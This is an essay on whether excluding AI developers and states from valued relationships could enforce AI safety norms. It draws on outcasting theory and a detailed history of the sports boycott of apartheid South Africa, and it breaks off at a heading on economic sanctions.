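# Can Reputational Isolation Enforce AI Safety Norms on States and Firms?

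## What reputational isolation is and how it is supposed to work

Reputational isolation means responding to an actor's conduct by excluding it from relationships, events or memberships that it values, both to express disapproval and to impose a loss. The best-known case is the refusal of foreign athletes and academics to deal with South Africa under apartheid. It is an open question whether the same method could make the developers of advanced AI, and the states behind them, follow safety norms, and the question matters mainly because the ordinary means of enforcement are so limited.

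Frontier developers are companies or state bodies that train AI models at or near the most capable level. An AI safety norm is a practice expected of them, such as testing a model before release, publishing a safety framework (a document that sets out which dangers the company checks for and what it will do if it finds them), reporting incidents, or accepting an outside audit. Many of these norms are promises that companies can drop. Some have become law in particular places, but with fines that a frontier developer could easily afford. States are even harder to hold to these norms because no world authority can compel them. The closest thing to one, the UN Security Council, cannot act against the United States or China because each holds a veto. Exclusion requires no police or Security Council vote, only people who control something the rule-breaker wants and are willing to withhold it.

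### Isolation and its neighbours

In reputational isolation, the excluders are the people doing the isolating, and the target is the state, firm or institution whose conduct they want to change. Several other forms of pressure look similar but work differently.

Shaming is public criticism or a poor rating that takes away no access. Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation, ranks countries every year by perceived corruption, and ministers from the lowest-ranked countries still attend the same summits. Material sanctions work through economic or military loss. In August 1990, for example, the Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq after it invaded Kuwait. In a customer boycott, buyers stop buying, as activists urged shoppers to do with Nestlé in 1977 over its marketing of baby formula in poor countries. In divestment, investors sell their holdings. Norway announced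 in 2010 that its sovereign wealth fund had sold its shares in tobacco producers. Because somebody else buys the shares, the company's direct loss is usually slight, and most of the harm comes from the publicity.

Reputational penalties are not always easy to separate from material ones. One rough test is how much of the loss would remain if nobody knew the reason for it. An oil embargo would still do nearly all of its damage, but expulsion from a learned academy would do much less, since a good part of the penalty is that colleagues know about it. Shutting a company's products out of a market falls in between. Campaigners also tend to use several instruments at once, which makes it hard to credit any one of them with the result.

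### Outcasting

The fullest theory of enforcement by exclusion comes from international law. In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) argue that rules can be enforced without police, by denying rule-breakers "the benefits of social cooperation and membership". They call this outcasting, and use it to answer the old objection that international law is not really law because no police force stands behind it.

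Their main example is medieval Iceland, which governed itself from about 930 until it submitted to Norway in 1262–64. It had courts and a national assembly that met every June, but no army, sheriff or public prosecutor. A victim who wanted redress had to sue. If he won, the court imposed a fine of three marks for a petty offence and outlawry for a graver one. Lesser outlawry meant three years of banishment and the loss of one's property. Full outlawry meant exile for life, and anyone could kill the outlaw without penalty. A man who did not pay his fine became a lesser outlaw, and a lesser outlaw who did not leave became a full one. Anyone who sheltered an outlaw risked outlawry himself.

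Hathaway and Shapiro attribute the strength of this system partly to the landscape, since few Icelanders could survive without their neighbours. The rule against sheltering outlaws also mattered, because it kept them from getting help elsewhere. But enforcement in Iceland was not entirely peaceful, since the man who had won his case against a full outlaw had a duty to kill him. Hathaway and Shapiro accept that the system relied primarily, though not exclusively, on exclusion.

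Their other main historical case is classical canon law, the law of the medieval Catholic Church. The Church had legislators and an elaborate court system but no police of its own. Its characteristic sanction was excommunication, which cut an offender off from the sacraments and, in its severe form, from the company of other Christians.

Their main modern example is the World Trade Organization (WTO). When a member breaks the trade rules and loses the resulting case, WTO officials authorise the injured state to withdraw trade benefits from the offender, in proportion to the harm, rather than punishing it themselves. In *Outcasting*, a summary for the international-law blog Opinio Juris, the two scholars insist that this is "much more than simple shaming or shunning", because the violator loses something concrete after a formal ruling. Outcasting therefore only partly overlaps with reputational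 isolation. It includes plain trade retaliation, which may carry little stigma, and it enforces law, whereas a scientific society can isolate someone for breaking a norm that is not law.

One of their cases, the Montreal Protocol, bears closely on AI. The treaty limits the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. A country that cheats still benefits from the ozone that other countries protect, and nobody can punish it by taking that benefit away. The treaty's designers therefore added a private benefit that can be taken away. Members trade the controlled substances only with other members, and a violator can lose its trading rights. AI safety has much the same structure, because a developer that skips its tests still gains from the care its rivals take. Excluders have to withhold something else that the developer wants, such as customers, a conference slot or a seat on a committee.

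Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge several limits to outcasting. It does not work where there is little cooperation to withdraw. They give the example of Burma, which by 2011 was so isolated that other states had few benefits left to deny it. Outcasting also depends on detecting violations, and regulators of oil pollution at sea long struggled to trace a spill to a ship. It grows stronger as more participants join and may need some minimum number to work at all. Overuse can destroy the cooperation it is supposed to protect, which may be why most modern versions require a ruling first.

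They also point out that exclusion is strongest when the excluders can carry it out alone. A government can recall its ambassador whatever the other side does, but a port that forbids an unsafe tanker to sail needs the crew to obey or must use force. Conference organisers can turn away a company's paper without the company's cooperation. No one can cut off access to an open-weight model in this way, because anyone can download and run its trained parameters and the developer cannot take back the copies.

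Powerful states are also harder to isolate. The more a state contributes to a regime, the more the other members lose by casting it out, and the more tempted they are to overlook its offence. Antigua won a WTO case against the United States over restrictions on online gambling, and the arbitrator allowed it to suspend intellectual-property obligations worth up to $21 million a year. As of 2011 Antigua had not done so. The sum was a small fraction of what it had asked for, but Hathaway and Shapiro think its dependence on the United States probably mattered as much. The United States supplied 58.2 percent of Antigua's imports in 2007 and also provides the region's security. Anyone hoping to isolate a leading AI power, or a company whose chips or models everyone else uses, faces the same problem.

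A reply on the same blog, Opinio Juris' *Outcasting as Inclusion and Exclusion*, accepts the point about contributors and adds that exclusion has often come with a label of deviance or backwardness. European jurists once used such labels to justify colonial conquest, and governments that had no part in writing a safety norm could well be reminded of that history when others punish them for breaking it. In Opinio Juris' *Comment on Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro Outcasting*, the EU-law scholar Miguel Maduro raises a different concern about fairness. He thinks people would be afraid to live in a country that enforced its domestic law by outcasting, even if the method worked, because enforcement would be neither predictable nor the same for everyone. He also attributes the force of outcasting to states' dependence on one another, and expects it to grow as that dependence grows. By the same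 reasoning, it should weaken between countries that are cutting their ties.

### The argument in five premises

The case for isolating AI developers rests on five conditions. If all of them hold, the target has good reason to comply, but each holds only to a degree and can fail in a different way.

1. The breach can be seen. Outsiders must be able to tell whether the target kept the norm. This fails when the conduct happens inside a company, where a skipped test leaves no public trace, and when the norm is so vague that the company can plausibly claim to have met it.

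2. Enough excluders act together. The target may need only one open door, so a single large customer, host or government that breaks ranks can undo the effort. The condition also fails when the excluders depend on the target more than it depends on them, as Antigua did.

3. The target cannot easily replace what it loses. A company that cannot present at a conference may publish on its own website and reach more readers. A state may found a rival body or sell to its own population. Long exclusions give targets time to build these substitutes.

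4. The loss reaches those who decide. Exclusion often lands on researchers or athletes who do not set policy and may even oppose it. It also fails if the leaders do not care about the excluders' good opinion, or if defying foreigners makes them more popular at home.

5. There is a stated demand that is cheaper to meet than to resist. This fails if the excluders never say what would end the exclusion, or disagree about it, or add new demands once the target has met the old ones. It fails just as surely if compliance costs too much. A company that believes a six-month delay would lose it the market will put up with a lot of disapproval.

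The conditions are in tension. A bigger coalition is usually easier to assemble around a softer demand, so meeting the second condition can mean asking for little. A demand to publish a document is easy to meet and check, but a demand to hold back a finished model is burdensome, and outsiders may not know that the model exists.

### What would count as success

People who say that isolation worked may mean any of three results. The target may have changed its statements, by making a new promise, apologizing or publishing a new policy. It may have changed its practice in the field where it was excluded, as when a sports federation starts to pick racially mixed teams or a company starts to attach safety results to the papers it submits to a conference. Or it may have changed the underlying policy that provoked the exclusion, as when a government repeals its racial laws or a company stops releasing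 models that fail its tests.

One of these results can occur without the others. A target under pressure will look for the easiest concession that ends its exclusion, and that is usually a statement. It may even reform the sanctioned field to protect the underlying policy. A new statement is therefore weak evidence of any further change. Even when a policy changes after an exclusion, the exclusion may not have caused the change.

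### The norms on offer in December 2026

Three American states have written AI safety norms into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. For a company at the revenue threshold, that maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier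 developers. The audits begin in 2028.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it as a way of showing compliance with the EU's AI Act. The Act binds them whether or not they sign, and it requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Meta refused to sign the code but must still obey the Act, which allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

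The Seoul commitments of May 2024 are pledges that no regulator enforces. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised at an international summit to publish safety frameworks and define the level of risk they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level.

The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The name is misleading because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which appears as SpaceX in later White House statements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino,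 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports. Because the auditor's findings go to the company's own directors, outsiders who would exclude a company for a breach may never learn of one.

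The Accord had no timetable at first, but the companies agreed on one with the administration on 3 December. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards in place, and it "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

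Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no mechanism to enforce it. The article also quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers can reduce the risks. The participants also disagree about what they signed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done. The Accord's text leaves room for later laws.

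Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, but Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos both attended the White House lunch where the other executives agreed to it. Excluders could make access such as lunch with the president conditional on signing, though the host did not do so on this occasion.

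## What the sports boycott of apartheid South Africa changed

Apartheid was the system of racial rule that the National Party built in South Africa after winning the 1948 general election. Its laws classified every resident as white, black African, Indian or "Coloured" (a label mostly for people of mixed descent), determined where each group could live, and reserved political power for whites. Sport was also divided by race. When the Indian golfer Sewsunker "Papwa" Sewgolum beat 113 white rivals to win the Natal Open in 1963, he received his prize outside in the rain because the law barred him from the clubhouse.

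Foreign sports bodies began excluding white South African teams in 1956, had excluded most of them by the late 1970s, and readmitted them in 1991 and 1992 as apartheid collapsed. The process took thirty-five years, during which the government changed its sports policy several times without giving up apartheid. People who think isolation works often start from this sequence, but it is more useful to compare each exclusion with what the government or the sports bodies did next.

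### Exclusions and concessions, 1956 to 1977

The government announced its first formal sports policy in June 1956. Whites and non-whites would play separately, visiting teams that played whites would have to be white, and non-white bodies would have to seek international recognition through the white ones. Rademeyer, in *Entrenching Apartheid in South African Sport, 1948 to 1980*, notes that the government also promised to refuse passports to athletes who hoped to change these customs through a boycott. That year the International Table Tennis Federation expelled the all-white South African union. In 1960 FIFA, which runs world football, gave the white football association a year to reform, and it suspended the association in 1961.

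In October 1963 the International Olympic Committee (IOC) told the South African Olympic committee to accept the Olympic code and get the government to change its policy on racial discrimination in sport, or miss the 1964 Tokyo Games. Ministers replied that they would not change the policy to suit the IOC, and South Africa did not compete.

The first concession came in April 1967, when the prime minister, John Vorster, announced that South Africa would send a single mixed team, chosen on merit, to future Olympics, and that Maori rugby players and non-white cricketers could visit with foreign teams. He ruled out mixed trials for the Olympic team, so it was hard to see how anyone would judge merit. He conceded almost nothing on sport inside the country, saying that "no mixed sports between whites and non-whites will be practised locally," whatever the players' standard. Wilson, in *Changes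 in S.A. sport "window dressing"*, a 1981 article in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, used that line to measure how far the government had since moved.

This did not end the exclusion. The IOC invited South Africa to the 1968 Games in Mexico City, then withdrew the invitation after about 50 countries and black members of the American team threatened to stay away. Vorster's promise soon proved to be worth little in cricket. Basil D'Oliveira, a Coloured South African, had emigrated in 1960 and become an England player. The English selectors left him out of their 1968 tour to South Africa, then picked him when another player dropped out. Vorster called the squad a team of the anti-apartheid movement and refused to receive it, so the English cancelled the tour.

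Campaigners then targeted white South Africans' sports tours abroad. Stop the Seventy Tour and Britain's Anti-Apartheid Movement organised protests at every match of the 23-game British tour by the Springboks, the South African rugby team, in 1969–70, according to the movement's own history at AAM Archives. The players wanted to go home, but their managers, under pressure from Pretoria, kept them there. *A richly researched and compelling account of Britain's entanglements with apartheid sport*, Sikes's review of a recent history by Matthew Llewellyn and Toby Rider, describes how Britain's Labour government then intervened to stop the South African cricket tour due that summer, citing the risks to race relations and diplomacy.

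Also in May 1970, the IOC expelled South Africa by 35 votes to 28, with three abstentions. MacLean (2014), in *Revisiting (and Revising?) Sports Boycotts*, suggests that two provocations may have tipped some members towards the harshest penalty: an inflammatory speech by Frank Braun, the head of the South African Olympic committee, and the use of Olympic symbols at the "South African Games", which the country had staged to make up for missing the Mexico City Olympics.

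The government next responded in 1971 with "multinational" sport. This policy treated whites, Africans, Coloureds and Asians as four separate nations that could play one another at certain international events, but not in ordinary leagues at home. *Regaining Lost Ground and Countering the Anti-Apartheid Sports Movement* (Snyders, 2024) gives an early example from 1972, when an all-Coloured team and an all-African team each played the visiting English rugby side because the English union insisted on these matches to appease its critics. Snyders cites the historian Douglas Booth's view that the policy was meant to co-opt "middle-class urban blacks" and had nothing to do with enlightenment.

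In 1976 the government let the sports bodies decide who could receive Springbok colours, which until then only white athletes could earn. A cabinet minister, M. C. Botha, had declared that "no non-white will ever wear a Springbok blazer". In 1978 the distance runner Matthews Batswadi became the first black athlete to earn one.

By then the campaign was targeting countries that still played South Africa. The All Blacks, New Zealand's rugby team, toured there in 1976, and African states walked out of the Montreal Olympics when the IOC would not exclude New Zealand. They then threatened to boycott the 1978 Commonwealth Games in Edmonton. To save those Games, Commonwealth leaders met at the Gleneagles Hotel in Scotland in June 1977 and agreed to take "every practical step to discourage" sporting contact with South Africa. The leaders signed nothing and did not promise to prevent contact, but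 the agreement was enough to save the Games, and only Nigeria stayed away.

The concessions that followed these exclusions look small, but they hurt the National Party. At its Transvaal congress in September 1969, more than a thousand delegates unanimously approved three contested motions but divided on a fourth, which endorsed Vorster's sports policy. Albert Hertzog and 17 others would not support it. The party suspended its leading dissidents, who founded a rival to its right. In 1982 a quarrel over whether Coloured schoolboys could play in a rugby tournament helped to cause a second split, which produced the Conservative Party. One of the five conditions for isolation is that the loss must reach the people who make the decisions, and this condition held unusually well in South Africa. White politicians had to choose between voters who wanted the Springboks to play abroad and voters who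 would not accept the concessions this required.

### Real change or window dressing?

By 1980 the law allowed clubs to play regular multiracial competitions even when no foreign team was involved. That January two foreign delegations came to judge how much had changed. Dickie Jeeps of the British Sports Council led one, and Bernard Marie led the other, a group of eight French members of parliament and three sports administrators. Rademeyer's *No Normal Sport in an Abnormal Society* describes their conclusions.

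The Jeeps group thought that administrators in cricket, football and athletics had done everything they could and had met international requirements. It thought that other sports had made a start and that the rest needed every incentive to begin. It recommended ending isolation, partly because it feared that segregated sports would have no reason to integrate if integrated ones got no recognition. Marie's group also opposed boycotts and wanted France to resume relations with the integrated federations once the responsible sports bodies had verified that segregation was gone. But it disagreed about cricket, which it listed with rugby and tennis as sports that had not integrated.

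Two delegations that inspected South African sport in the same month disagreed about whether cricket, one of the two sports that mattered most to whites, was integrated. Both could tour the country and question officials, but they had no agreed test for integration.

Critics attacked both reports. Peter Hain, who had led Stop the Seventy Tour, said that some of the Jeeps group seemed blind to how racist a picture their own report gave. Members of the group complained of "an unconscious bias in favour of the South African establishment". The most important reply came from the South African Council on Sport (SACOS), formed in 1973 by non-racial sports bodies that rejected racial classification and would not join the white federations on the government's terms. SACOS invited the dissenting British members to come back and investigate, but the government refused them visas.

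SACOS summed up its case in the slogan "No normal sport in an abnormal society". It argued that two teams could not compete fairly if their players had grown up with different schools, wages, food and training grounds. Wilson added in his article that black players could not afford the fees of the better clubs and that the state spent far less on their facilities. He also thought the reforms served a wider strategy, in which the government would relax the pettier rules and favour a small black middle class to keep the rest of the black population subordinate.

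The government went further in early 1982, when it amended the Group Areas Act, which restricted where each race could live and gather, and the Liquor Act, which kept the races from drinking together. A white football team could now play in a black township without a permit, and players from both teams could share changing rooms and drink together afterwards. Sports Illustrated's 1983 report *Swirling Shades of Gray* describes sport after these changes. At a stadium in Soweto, the black township outside Johannesburg, white players appeared on both sides before more than 55,000 people. The next day, two local amateur teams played nearby on a strip of dirt less than 30 yards wide. Near Cape Town, police at a roadblock turned back a Coloured team on its way to a game in a black township, although the new law allowed it. In Durban, the 16-year-old swimming champion Anita Giguel trained in a 25-metre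 municipal pool, where 40 swimmers shared two lanes for two hours each evening.

The government also ran a covert campaign to make sport look more integrated than it was. In 1973 the Bureau for State Security, the main secret service, set up the Committee for Fairness in Sport, which posed as an independent group. According to Snyders, it used paid agents, planted articles and newspaper reports of progress towards integration. Its chairman was the fertiliser magnate Louis Luyt, and the golfer Gary Player was a trustee. Leslie Sehume, a black sports editor, toured abroad telling audiences that the boycott harmed black athletes. He also argued that the exiled campaigners, many of them Indian or Coloured, had no right to speak for the black majority. Snyders judges that the campaign had little effect, though it did make some countries and individuals more comfortable about keeping their ties.

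The evidence suggests that the boycott changed how sport was run but left the wider apartheid policy intact. Top Black and Coloured athletes gained access to teams, grounds and money that the law had denied them in 1967. Most black players saw little difference, and the government exempted sport from certain laws so that it could keep those laws for everything else.

### How the boycott leaked

The Gleneagles Agreement depended on governments that disagreed about what it meant. Margaret Thatcher, who took office in Britain in 1979, read "every practical step" to mean sending an official letter to any team that planned to tour and refusing it public money, which most teams had never asked for. Her ministers said that a free society could not stop people from travelling to play. Yet in early 1980 she pressed British athletes hard to boycott the Moscow Olympics over the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.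 Most of the team went anyway, and anti-apartheid campaigners wondered why rugby players bound for South Africa had not faced the same pressure.

The United Nations then tried to embarrass individual players. Its Special Committee against Apartheid announced in October 1980 that it would list people who played in South Africa, and it published the first register in May 1981. Seventy-two of the names were British, more than from any other country. Several African states refused entry to players on the list, so anyone who played in South Africa now risked losing matches elsewhere as well as being embarrassed. Guyana had already taken similar action in early 1981, when it deported the English bowler Robin Jackman, who had spent years playing in South Africa. England called off its match in Guyana in response.

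But the penalties for playing in South Africa were uneven, and South Africans could pay foreign players to come. After the International Cricket Conference refused to readmit South Africa, white cricket officials there hired foreign players for "rebel" tours against the wishes of the players' own federations. Twelve English cricketers arrived in secret in 1982 for a tour that South African Breweries sponsored, and the English authorities banned them from the national team for three years. Sri Lankan, West Indian and Australian teams followed. In 1986 most of New Zealand's best rugby players toured as the "Cavaliers", largely at the expense of South African companies. Their union suspended them for one match, and most were free to play in the World Cup the next year.

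A few athletes got around the ban on their own. The runner Zola Budd obtained British citizenship in ten days in 1984 and ran for Britain at the Los Angeles Olympics. In 1989 David Tsebe, a black marathon runner, entered the Honolulu race under a false name, posing as a Paraguayan. He allegedly chose to finish second to avoid attention.

MacLean explains why these substitutes did not satisfy South African fans. A rugby or cricket match counts as an official international only if the sport's world federation approves it, and no rival federation could confer the same status. A country that loses an oil supplier can usually find another, but a country that lost its place in world rugby had only its own provincial competitions and hired visitors, which everyone knew were not equivalent. MacLean adds that some sports mattered far more than others. White South Africans could do without table tennis,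 but Afrikaners, the Dutch-descended whites who dominated the National Party, saw rugby as proof of national strength.

Rugby was also the sport the boycott reached last. Official teams from Britain and France still toured South Africa in 1980, and England's did in 1984. The International Rugby Board never expelled South Africa, but it did not invite the country to the first two World Cups, in 1987 and 1991. By MacLean's count, full rugby isolation lasted at most six years, from the end of the Cavaliers' tour until 1992. He has little doubt that an earlier and more complete break would have deprived white South Africa of a major part of its cultural strength. Nobody can test that, but it fits rugby officials' alarm once the break came.

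The rebel tours sometimes backfired on their organisers by giving sports bodies a reason to tighten the boycott. Rademeyer recounts that several Australian players offered to tour officially after the 1987 World Cup. Danie Craven, the president of the white rugby board, declined because the Cavaliers' tour had already damaged South Africa's chances of readmission. A month later a team from the South Sea Islands arrived after secret negotiations. The International Rugby Board called an emergency meeting on South Africa's membership, and the South Africans had to promise that there would be no more such tours. In 1989 cricket's governing body agreed to ban adult players for five years if they joined an unofficial national team in South Africa.

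### The rising price of readmission

The boycott began with a demand about sport. The South African Sports Association, founded by activists in 1958, wanted black athletes to have the same chance to compete as whites, and New Zealand protesters in 1960 marched under the slogan "No Maoris, No Tour". By the late 1960s many campaigners were demanding an end to apartheid itself. Their demands grew partly because SACOS argued that fair sport was impossible in an unfair country. Newly independent African and Asian states had also entered world sport, and the government had answered the narrower demand with multinationalism.

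In 1983 the president of the white cricket union, Joe Pamensky, said that South Africa would never be readmitted without political change that satisfied the world. That year a South African consular official in New York complained to Sports Illustrated: "Every time we clear the high jump, they put the pegs a notch higher." In 1987 Joseph Garba, who chaired the UN committee, named four conditions for readmission, none of which a cricket administrator could deliver: the abolition of the homelands (the territories to which the government assigned black citizens), a single education system, equal access to sports facilities, and an end to economic apartheid.

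He had a point about incentives, even if the early demands were easier to meet than he claimed. A target that expects a new demand after each concession has less reason to concede again. Cricket officials had been seeking readmission since at least 1980, and after the rebuff of 1983 they relied more heavily on rebel tours and did little to win over the non-racial cricketers. The government had even less reason to concede. It could accept mixed teams at the risk of losing some right-wing voters, but ending apartheid meant giving up power, and sports tours alone could not make that worthwhile for a ruling party.

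The narrower demand had its own weakness, though. If the boycott had ended once a sport picked mixed teams, the government could have got its teams back into world sport by adding a few black players, and the Jeeps group would have readmitted cricket as early as 1980. The larger demand also changed what white sports officials wanted from their own government. Reforming their clubs would no longer get them back in, so they needed a political settlement, which meant talks with the African National Congress (ANC), the banned liberation movement.

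Rugby went first, in 1988, when Craven and Luyt, who had fronted the secret service's sports committee fifteen years earlier, flew to Harare, Zimbabwe, to meet the non-racial rugby union. Thabo Mbeki and Alfred Nzo of the ANC attended. The two unions declared that they would merge. The government, the Conservative Party and members of the Broederbond, a secret society of influential Afrikaners, all denounced Craven for meeting a banned organisation, while SACOS reprimanded the non-racial side for dealing with an "apartheid-controlled" body. Craven had put ending the ban on international rugby ahead of respecting his government's ban on the ANC. The unions did not merge until March 1992.

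In January 1990 a rebel English cricket team under Mike Gatting landed in Johannesburg, where several thousand demonstrators were waiting and police used dogs, tear gas and batons to hold them back. The National Sports Congress, a new body close to the ANC, organised protests around the matches. On 2 February President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC. Less than two weeks later the cricket union's director, Ali Bacher, cancelled the second test match and cut the one-day games from seven to four, and in return the protesters agreed to leave the remaining games alone. Bacher admitted that the union had underestimated how much ill feeling the tour would cause. Within about nine months the white and non-racial cricketers had removed nearly every obstacle to forming a single board.

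De Klerk's speech came before the tour collapsed, and Bacher himself said that politics had overtaken the tour. The protests pushed white cricket into a merger, but cricket did not create the political opening that gave the protests such force.

The final terms were also weaker than Garba's. In 1991 the IOC set four conditions, all about sport, including normal relations among the country's sporting groups and renewed ties with African neighbours. When de Klerk repealed the main apartheid laws in mid-1991, the IOC and most Olympic sports lifted their bans and the UN ended its register. The homelands still existed, and black South Africans could not vote until 1994. Campaigners who had increased their demands for thirty years accepted partial concessions, with the ANC's blessing, because they wanted to reward the start of negotiations.

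### The 1992 referendum

Readmission to international sport gave white South Africans something to lose again, and this soon became an issue in a referendum. After the Conservative Party won a by-election in February 1992, de Klerk asked white voters whether they wanted the negotiations to continue. They voted on 17 March, five days before the South African cricket team was due to play a semi-final in its first World Cup. Supporters of a Yes vote could argue that a No would send the country's teams back into isolation. About 69 percent voted Yes, on a turnout of roughly 85 percent.

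Cricket probably deserves a little of the credit, but sport decided the result only if more than a quarter of the Yes voters would have chosen No without it. Voters also considered renewed economic sanctions, the risk of civil war and their trust in de Klerk. *What do we Think*, the South African Institute of International Affairs' sixth survey of white opinion, from the same year, found that whites accepted reform within limits, and negotiations only reluctantly. People with these views were open to practical arguments, and sport was one of several.

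Solid polling on how much whites minded losing international sport is hard to find. *What Do We Think* (du Pisani, 1990), the institute's previous survey, analysed questionnaires from 1,602 whites in January 1990, just before de Klerk's speech, and reported a "thumbs up" for mixed sport in schools. But a parent could approve of that without caring whether the Springboks toured, and a rugby fanatic who longed for tours could oppose it. Claims that whites were desperate to return to international sport therefore rest mainly on what they did. The government ran a secret committee to break the boycott, companies paid foreign cricketers to defy their own boards, and Craven went to Harare knowing that his government would be furious. These actions show that officials, sponsors and politicians minded a good deal, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary voters.

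### How much credit the boycott deserves

Rademeyer thinks the sports boycott should on balance count as a success, and argues that it carried special weight because Western countries would not cut off trade completely. Gemmell, in *The Politics of South African Cricket*, argues that cricket assisted reform. MacLean calls the campaign the only international sports boycott to have achieved its long-term goal, but says it was not the most significant factor in apartheid's collapse. These two judgements can both be true, since a campaign's goal may be achieved mostly through other people's efforts. He says the boycott worked by damaging the cultural security of the dominant whites.

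A subtler argument for the boycott is that the sporting concessions of the 1970s helped to undo apartheid, even though the government made them as window-dressing to protect it. Apartheid rested on the idea that races could not mix without friction. Once the government let a Coloured man play for the Springboks and white footballers play in Soweto, it had admitted to its own supporters that mixing was possible, and the remaining laws became harder to defend as necessary. The Afrikaner right feared this, which is why it split the party over rugby and the Olympics. But whites could also treat sport as a special case, and many apparently did for more than a decade.

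The sceptics' best evidence is how long apartheid survived the boycott. The IOC expelled South Africa in 1970, and apartheid's main laws stayed in force for another twenty-one years. In 1987 delegates to an anti-apartheid sports conference in Harare estimated that the country was shut out of at least 90 percent of world sport. By then the government had declared a national state of emergency and was cracking down on black protest. If losing international sport had been enough to change the rulers' minds, it should have done so in those years.

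Still, the boycott does seem to have changed the government's sports policy repeatedly. In 1963 ministers told the IOC that they would not change anything for its sake. By 1978 a black runner had been awarded Springbok colours, and by 1982 parliament had rewritten two apartheid laws to benefit athletes. Township revolts and the government's efforts to win over the black middle class also pushed toward reform, but they don't explain why sport got exemptions that housing and schools did not, whereas the threat of losing international fixtures does. The boycott contributed less to the end of apartheid as a whole, and its effect cannot be cleanly separated from that of other pressures. It kept the issue in front of white voters who ignored UN resolutions, and it gave men like Craven a reason to meet the ANC before their government would do so openly.

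## Economic pressure and the other causes of apartheid's end

In his speech of 2 February 1990, de Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC, legalised the Communist Party, promised to free Nelson Mandela and repeal apartheid laws, and offered to negotiate. By then foreign teams had been refusing to play South Africa for decades. Foreign banks had stopped lending to it, the US Congress had banned many of its exports, and the UN had forbidden arms sales. Black townships had risen against the government in 1984, and the Berlin Wall had fallen less than three months before the speech.

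No one can measure how much each cause contributed, because there is no second South Africa with the same revolt and the same Cold War but without, say, the sanctions. The pressures also reinforced each other. In September 1984 a new constitution gave Indian and Coloured voters their own chambers of parliament but gave black Africans no representation. The riots that followed pushed foreign governments and companies to act. Hamill argues in *FW de Klerk's Great Leap Forward revisited (II)* that there would probably have been far fewer sanctions without the revolt, and partly for that reason he ranks internal pressure first.

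Asking the people involved does not settle the matter. De Klerk said at first that sanctions had been irrelevant and even counterproductive, but twenty years later he said that they had probably cost 1.5 percent of growth a year. A leader has more reason to deny that foreigners forced his concessions just after making them than in retirement. Klotz (1996), in *Norms and sanctions*, points out that supporting sanctions was illegal, so few ordinary South Africans would have credited them in public.

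### Revolt at home and the end of the Cold War

The Marxist writer Callinicos argues that the risings of 1984–86 persuaded leading members of the government that talks with the ANC were unavoidable, because black workers stayed organised even after the state of emergency had ended the risings. In his view, both sides had concluded that neither could decisively defeat the other.

One objection is that by 1990 the government seemed to be in control. In the South African Institute of International Affairs' survey of January 1990, 76.7 percent of white respondents agreed that the police and army could control unrest indefinitely, up from 73.4 percent in 1988. (Du Pisani's commentary describes a steep fall, but it compares only those who "definitely" agreed in 1990 with everyone who agreed in 1988.) However, the public knew little about the state of the townships. Politicsweb's *There was no alternative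 to negotiations* argues that official secrecy and emergency restrictions on the press hid an underlying revolutionary situation. That would explain why the leaders were more worried than their voters, but the claim is hard to check because the state kept the information to itself.

De Klerk stressed the end of the Cold War as a cause. The ANC had relied on Eastern Europe for military training and money, and Mikhail Gorbachev was winding down Soviet support for armed struggles abroad. With its allies gone and socialism discredited, the ANC looked safer to legalise. De Klerk later said the circumstances for a settlement "would never again be so favourable".

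Hamill thinks this account is too flattering to Pretoria, which also lost from the change. It could no longer blame its troubles on Moscow or offer itself to the West as an ally against communism, and the crowds bringing down governments in Prague and East Berlin were alarming to a minority regime. He adds that the ANC went on to win most of what it wanted in the negotiations. But de Klerk could still have decided to negotiate because he expected the ANC to be weak, even if he was wrong.

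If the end of the Cold War did matter, it did so by influencing the leadership rather than white public opinion. In January 1990, only about a quarter of white respondents thought that the government exaggerated the communist threat, and about 4 percent definitely agreed that the Soviet Union was abandoning its involvement in southern Africa. The end of the Cold War also explains the timing of the speech better than the motive for it, because a safer moment to negotiate is only useful to a government that already has some reason to negotiate.

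That reason may have been building for years. De Klerk (2010), in *The Day De Klerk Changed the Course of History*, rejects the idea that he suddenly converted and points to large changes in National Party policy well before he took over. His account could be true whatever caused those changes, and foreign pressure may have been one of the causes.

### What economic sanctions cost

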